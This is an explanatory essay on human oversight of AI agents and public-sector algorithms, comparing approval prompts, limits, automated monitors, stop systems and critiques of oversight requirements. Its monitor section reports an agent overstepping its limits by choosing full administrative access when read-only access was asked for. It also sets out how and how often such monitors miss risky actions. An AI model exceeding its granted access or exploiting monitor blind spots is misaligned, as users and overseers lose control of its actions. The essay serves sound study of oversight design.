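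Permanent permission leaves a gap in oversight because a later command may resemble the approved one but do more. CodeBuddy therefore monitors commands as they run and asks again about suspicious ones. In Tencent's example, a developer has allowed the agent to fetch a documentation page. If the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, it may need new approval.

X0PA, a company whose agents help with recruitment, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. It also trains recruiters to recognise cases the agents tend to misjudge, such as unusual careers. Both checkpoints come before an important decision, but a recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list when shortlisting would still miss a good applicant near the bottom.

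The tier of an action also depends on how the organisation arranges its work. If the invented employer holds all messages in an outbox until the next morning, the recruiter can take back a rejection. She can also review the day's messages together, and may notice that 30 of them are addressed to drivers. An organisation can also restrict what the agent can reach. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, reduced the burden on its staff by letting coding agents run some commands in a sandbox, a closed environment, without constantly asking for approval.

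### Limits on money, time and volume

Setting limits on an agent lets a person make one decision in advance instead of many while the agent works. In another of IMDA's cases, the data privacy company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total. The transfer limit is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Dedicated hardware blocks anything outside these limits and records every step.

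This protects strongly against an agent that tries to pay out ten times too much, but it doesn't protect at all against one that swaps two employees' salaries, since the total stays the same. The director would have to find that mistake in the log or hear about it from the employee who was paid less.

Limits on volume work similarly. If the hypothetical employer limits its agents to 20 rejections an hour and someone checks the log every three hours, a fault can affect at most 60 applicants before a check. The person who sets the limit can choose how much harm a mistake may do without knowing what the mistake will be. IMDA likewise recommends that an agent's permissions expire after a set time or at the end of a session.

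### A monitor in place of the person

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking many Claude Code users to approve actions and made an automated monitor the default. In this "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check, because users can review and undo the edits. The monitor, a second AI model, examines riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the monitor assesses what the script does, which partly addresses the problem of harmless-looking steps.

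When the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system automatically involves the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control, which the monitor blocked.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both the monitor and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the monitor alone.

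The 89% applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. Anthropic had earlier tested the monitor on 52 real actions in which an agent went further than the user wanted, and the monitor missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed software change does not clearly give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

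The person who gave the instruction knows better than the monitor what she meant, so an organisation could have the monitor refer an action to her whenever it detects a danger and can only infer her consent. The testers' poor results are only weak evidence against this approach, because the setting was artificial and the testers had not chosen the project.

More referrals would also mean more false alarms. Anthropic's monitor uses a fast filter, then a slower check of what the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At these rates, the hypothetical recruiter's 900 actions an hour would produce about 77 false alarms with the filter alone and about four with both stages. She could investigate four properly, but would have less than a minute for each of 77.

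Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it wants people to leave running for longer. Even so, the experiment is fairly convincing evidence that a monitor catches more of the obvious dangers than people clicking through prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

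### Stopping an agent

When agents act quickly, people need to be able to stop them quickly. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described a system that tracks and stops the models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and also halts if the system fails. This prevents models from running when there is no way to stop them.

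The 35 seconds start when someone or something decides to intervene. At 900 actions an hour, the invented recruiter's agents would take eight or nine more actions in that time. If she needed ten minutes to notice the fault and decide to intervene, they would take another 150. A faster stop button would therefore help her much less than an earlier warning. OpenAI connects Control Room to systems that monitor its models for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend).

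Halting an agent's output does not undo its earlier actions, and it can leave work half finished. An agent that stops after cancelling an interview but before booking a new one leaves the applicant with no appointment. The employer needs a list of the tasks that were in progress and a person to complete them.

### Three specifications and the six questions

IMDA's framework covers organisations that use agents. Its current version, from May 2026, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. OpenAI's 35-second limit applies to its own research computers.

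Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft published on 14 September 2026, sets limits on how the company's in-house models should behave (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Microsoft wants it to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the code, models must put human control above finishing a task, accept shutdown, and fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

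The table uses the six questions of an oversight specification to compare IMDA's framework, Microsoft's rules on shutdown and failing a task, and OpenAI's limit. "Left open" means the rule or limit does not itself settle the question.

| Question | IMDA's framework | Microsoft's two rules | OpenAI's 35-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | People with the expertise to judge the agent's actions | Left open | Left open |
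| What do they look at? | Short requests that make the risk clear, plans, and alerts | Left open | Left open, though monitors can supply alerts |
| When do they look? | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Left open | Left open, but output stops within 35 seconds of a decision |
| With what authority? | To approve, reject or edit, and to halt the agent | To shut the model down | To stop or pause a research job |
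| With what support? | Training on common failures, and automated monitoring | A model that does not work around the rules | A central system connected to every research job that runs a model |
| How would anyone know it works? | Rates of override, response times and reviewers with unusual patterns | Left open | By timing the halt |

An organisation could use all three together. Microsoft's rules would make a model accept a stop order, OpenAI's limit specifies how quickly the order takes effect, and IMDA's framework helps to decide who gives it and when. Only OpenAI's limit contains a number that somebody could check with a stopwatch. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft is asking for feedback on its draft, so its rules could still change.

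IMDA's advice is the most useful to the invented employer. IMDA suggests that people could be required to justify both approvals and rejections of high-risk actions in writing. This avoids the fault in the Polish job centres, where only disagreeing with the system took extra work. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable, so an agent cannot go ahead while the recruiter is away. Its suggestion to include a confidence score in approval requests is more doubtful, because people in the Google DeepMind study did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its verdict and score.

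The framework's measures of success are also weak. IMDA suggests tracking override rates and response times, but neither measures how many harmful actions people approve. A quick response can still be adequate, since four seconds may be plenty of time to review a request to open a familiar database.

Seeded errors would be a better measure. As in Anthropic's experiment, the invented employer could occasionally change the text of a prompt without changing the underlying action. For example, the recruiter might see a request to reject every applicant for a post. The software would have to discard her answer and then ask her about the real action.

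## When should human oversight not be relied on?

An organisation that tests its overseers may find that they catch few errors, or introduce as many as they correct. It can then improve the oversight or rely on something else. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that policymakers have neglected the option of relying on something else, and that requiring human oversight can itself do harm.

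### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of public bodies' algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, which generally means that a reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information. None of the 41 requires anyone to test, before use, how well people and the algorithm work together.

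The survey is better evidence of which ideas were in circulation than of how common each was. Ten of the documents concern American risk assessment tools that Green chose because they were controversial. He also worked from the 2021 draft of the AI Act rather than the final text.

He then argues that people cannot do what these policies ask. A token click by a person may be enough to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions. People given discretion make mistakes both by trusting the system too much and by wrongly overriding it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Requirements for "meaningful" input are little better, because explanations can increase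 people's trust in wrong outputs and training does not eliminate automation bias.

This evidence better supports the claim that people usually do not oversee AI effectively than the claim that they cannot. Green himself mentions hotline workers in Allegheny County who overrode many faulty scores, and later research found that people who are better than an AI at a task tend to improve on its results. Whether an override is a mistake also depends on the goal. A judge who jails someone with a low risk score may know of a threat to a witness. Still, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites a study in which following the algorithm would have considerably reduced incarceration without harming public safety.

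Green also claims that oversight requirements make faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because the score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

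In the ruling, a court relied on human discretion to justify permitting a tool it had doubts about. Courts might still have used COMPAS without a promise of oversight, and Green does not compare places with and without such a promise. The reassurance can also be partly true. Allegheny County defended its score by pointing to its workers' discretion, and the workers did exercise that discretion.

### Proof before use

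Green proposes that a public agency justify a system in writing before adopting it. He would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate they were. For the rest, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. Walter counts Green among those who would abandon oversight, but Green does not want to remove people and let algorithms run alone.

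| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm does most or all of the work | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Before people and the algorithm work together, the agency must show by experiment that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing members of the public first, since they are quick and cheap to recruit, and then practitioners. The public or an elected body would review the report and could refuse approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018.

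Applying Green's questions to the invented hiring example would divide the work between the system and the recruiters. Checking whether a driver has a licence needs little discretion, so the system could do it if it reads licences reliably. Judging whether a shopkeeper could manage a hotel needs much more discretion, so recruiters would do that themselves unless a trial showed that the system's ratings helped. A private employer, which has no city council to approve its report, could submit it to its workers' representatives.

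Others have made similar proposals. Walter wanted the AI Act to require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use, comparing results with and without human intervention. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who cannot in practice judge independently, and calls for explicit tests of whether they have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation to do so.

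When a test shows that human oversight fails, the right remedy depends on the kind of failure. Walter's policy brief recommends limiting or prohibiting human oversight where it does not prevent harm or makes matters worse. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine recommends instead that nobody use the system in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. For example, if reviewers mostly change correct ratings from an accurate system to wrong ones, the employer should take them off that work. If the system discriminates and the reviewers don't notice, removing them would not protect anyone, so the employer should withdraw the system.

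Requiring proof before deployment can block systems that would have helped. Suppose the employer's recruiters would misjudge 120 applications a day without AI, and the system alone would misjudge 60. Over six months of testing, or about 125 working days, the recruiters would misjudge 7,500 more applications than the system would have. Green places the burden of proof on the algorithm, although nobody may have tested the unaided recruiters either.

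However, the employer would not know those error rates without testing. It could let the system rate applications for a few weeks while recruiters decided as before, without seeing the ratings. That would delay the system's introduction only briefly and expose no applicant to its mistakes. The employer could then introduce the system for one type of job and test the reviewers there. Demanding proof is easier to justify when the trial is short and the possible harm is severe.

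### Who takes the blame?

Green also argues that oversight requirements shift responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

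One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps and made the accident much worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. She makes a similar point about Air France Flight 447. The pilots responded wrongly, but at the worst stage a stall warning sounded whenever they correctly lowered the nose.

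The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain, and investigators had worked for months before the accidents became public. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident becomes news immediately. The operator's position matters too. Operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

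If an employer installs a stop button that reviewers have no realistic chance of using in time, the reviewers may look more responsible for a mistake without having gained any control over it.

Elish chose the accidents she describes to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Recent experiments give some support for the pattern. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome when that person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In *Don't blame me*, overseers with only one available action held the AI's developer no more responsible than overseers with six did. Limiting people's choices may therefore not lead them to hold whoever set the limits more responsible.

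Sometimes the overseer deserves the blame, as when a recruiter with authority, information and enough time approves ratings without reading them. For other cases, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) recommends that the law take account of failures outside the person's control, and *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability to people outside the loop, whose choices shape AI products. More simply, the employer could record in its oversight specification which manager set the review time at 90 seconds.

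### What is the person there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that a rule requiring human involvement should state the human's role. Otherwise nobody can tell which powers the person needs or whether the arrangement has worked. They list nine roles, some less respectable than others. The table applies these roles to the invented employer.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Whom the employer would need |
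|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adjust for unusual cases | A recruiter who knows the job, has time and can change ratings |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Someone who can halt it and recruit without it |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Someone who understands how the rating came about, even if they cannot change it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Someone with time to listen to the applicant |
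| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Someone with real control over it |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something | Anyone |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Someone whose approval takes time |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | An employee |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Someone who can enter applicants' information and explain the result |

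One person can fill several oversight roles but may be good at one and useless at another. A recruiter who reliably spots misread certificates does nothing for applicants' dignity if she never speaks to them. An adviser who patiently explains rejections by telephone may not know whether a foreign welding certificate is valid. A reviewer whose role is to slow decisions down fails at it by working quickly.

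Roles can also conflict. Many American states require doctors to consult a risk score before they prescribe controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind the score insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgment, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution. Doctors are therefore supposed to correct the score when it is wrong, but have a strong reason not to.

Organisations can state the human's role and still misdescribe it. Few would admit that they want someone to blame, and professionals can present protecting their jobs as a concern for safety. Crootof and colleagues suggest rewarding a well-defended description with lighter scrutiny and penalising an inaccurate one with fines or a presumption of bad faith. They also criticised the draft AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the combined system of people and machine. The final Act gives deployers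 more duties, but someone writing a specification under it must still decide whether the reviewers are there to correct ratings, explain them or listen to applicants.

### When a person is owed a human

Several of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, which leads to the best reply to Green. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects oversight with fairness because people may correct bias, answer for decisions and respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. In its example, a teacher learns that a failing student has to care for siblings at home, and extends a deadline. An automated system might have marked the student's work correctly and still treated the student unfairly.

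The argument that oversight makes people accountable for decisions is weaker. Corrêa and colleagues reason that oversight helps to assign liability to people because an AI system cannot be legally liable. But the law can hold an employer liable without naming a reviewer.

Arguments from dignity for human involvement come in two forms. The stronger holds that a machine that makes an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, so human involvement matters in itself. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "anachronistic". The weaker holds that human involvement matters because a human can listen, consider the context and let the person object. Green accepts part of the weaker argument. He thinks ethical and contextual decisions require human judgment, but doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

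Neither form gives much support to a reviewer who approves a rating in four seconds. The employer would do more for applicants' dignity by offering a 15-minute conversation with a recruiter who can reopen the case. If 2% of the 1,200 applicants accepted, these conversations would take six hours a day, a fifth of the team's time. Recruiters may feel more empathy for applicants like themselves, so the employer should check who benefits.

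How much accuracy to give up for dignity depends on the decision. Crootof and colleagues suggest that courts might keep human judges in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better, whereas dignity doesn't require a human to decide whether to intercept an incoming missile. Hiring falls somewhere in between. An applicant who loses an interview because a reviewer changed a correct rating also has a complaint, and having a human involved probably doesn't make up for the mistake.

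### Poor design or an impossible task?

Walter replies to Green that oversight has value but needs more careful implementation. He cites an experiment he ran with two colleagues, in which a simple explanation helped more people recognise that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their recognition of bias and their decisions. He expects feedback to be most promising where the task, the algorithm and the people stay the same, which is rarely true for long when a provider keeps updating its product.

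Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, likewise call for arrangements that go beyond simple "human approval". Careful design is possible; American railway rules, for example, require designers of automatic train controls to allow for operators' limited memory and capacity to process information. Crootof and colleagues describe these rules as a success but acknowledge that such detailed regulation is costly and may not be worthwhile where mistakes don't threaten lives.

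Green calls the potential for improvement an open empirical question, but he shares Bainbridge's doubt that people can check a system that outperforms them. The possibility of better design justifies more trials, but it doesn't protect today's applicants unless a trial succeeds.

### When other safeguards should carry the weight

Some systems act faster than people can react. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. The car was a Volvo whose own automatic braking would probably have stopped it in time, but the Volvo's safety features were off whenever Uber's software was driving. An automatic limit was the right safeguard here. The employer can solve the problem more easily by holding rejections overnight.

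Other errors cannot be detected in any single application, however carefully a recruiter reads it. Suppose the system selects 20% of men for interview and 15% of equally qualified women. A comparison of about 900 men and 900 women would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half the applicants are women, the employer receives that many applications in a day and a half. The employer should therefore rely on audits of aggregate results for this kind of error, and give the auditor authority to restrict the system.

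A system that needs constant correction should not be in use, at least not for that task. Michigan used its MIDAS system to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those a human had reviewed. The reviewers may well have helped, although the two sets of cases may have differed. But a process that falsely accuses nearly half its targets even with human review needs repair or withdrawal rather than more reviewers. Green gives the same advice for any algorithm that officials would trust only if people frequently overrode it.

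Limiting the system's use may be enough when its faults are concentrated in certain cases. If badly scanned forms cause 10 of the hypothetical system's 60 daily errors, the employer can stop using it on scanned forms until the software company fixes the problem. If the system's purpose is unacceptable, the only adequate response is not to deploy it, because good reviewers would only make it work better.

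These safeguards can allow organizations to reserve individual approval for the cases that most need it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reviewing a system's aggregate performance when approving it, monitoring the system in operation, and requiring a person to approve decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes that audits miss, and they give people a chance to be heard. But Green points out that appeals come only after the harm and help only people with the knowledge and means to use them. In Michigan, MIDAS sent its questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, and treated no reply as grounds to start collecting money. The employer should put its reasons and a simple way to object in the rejection letter itself, and should not take an applicant's silence as evidence that the rating was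 right.
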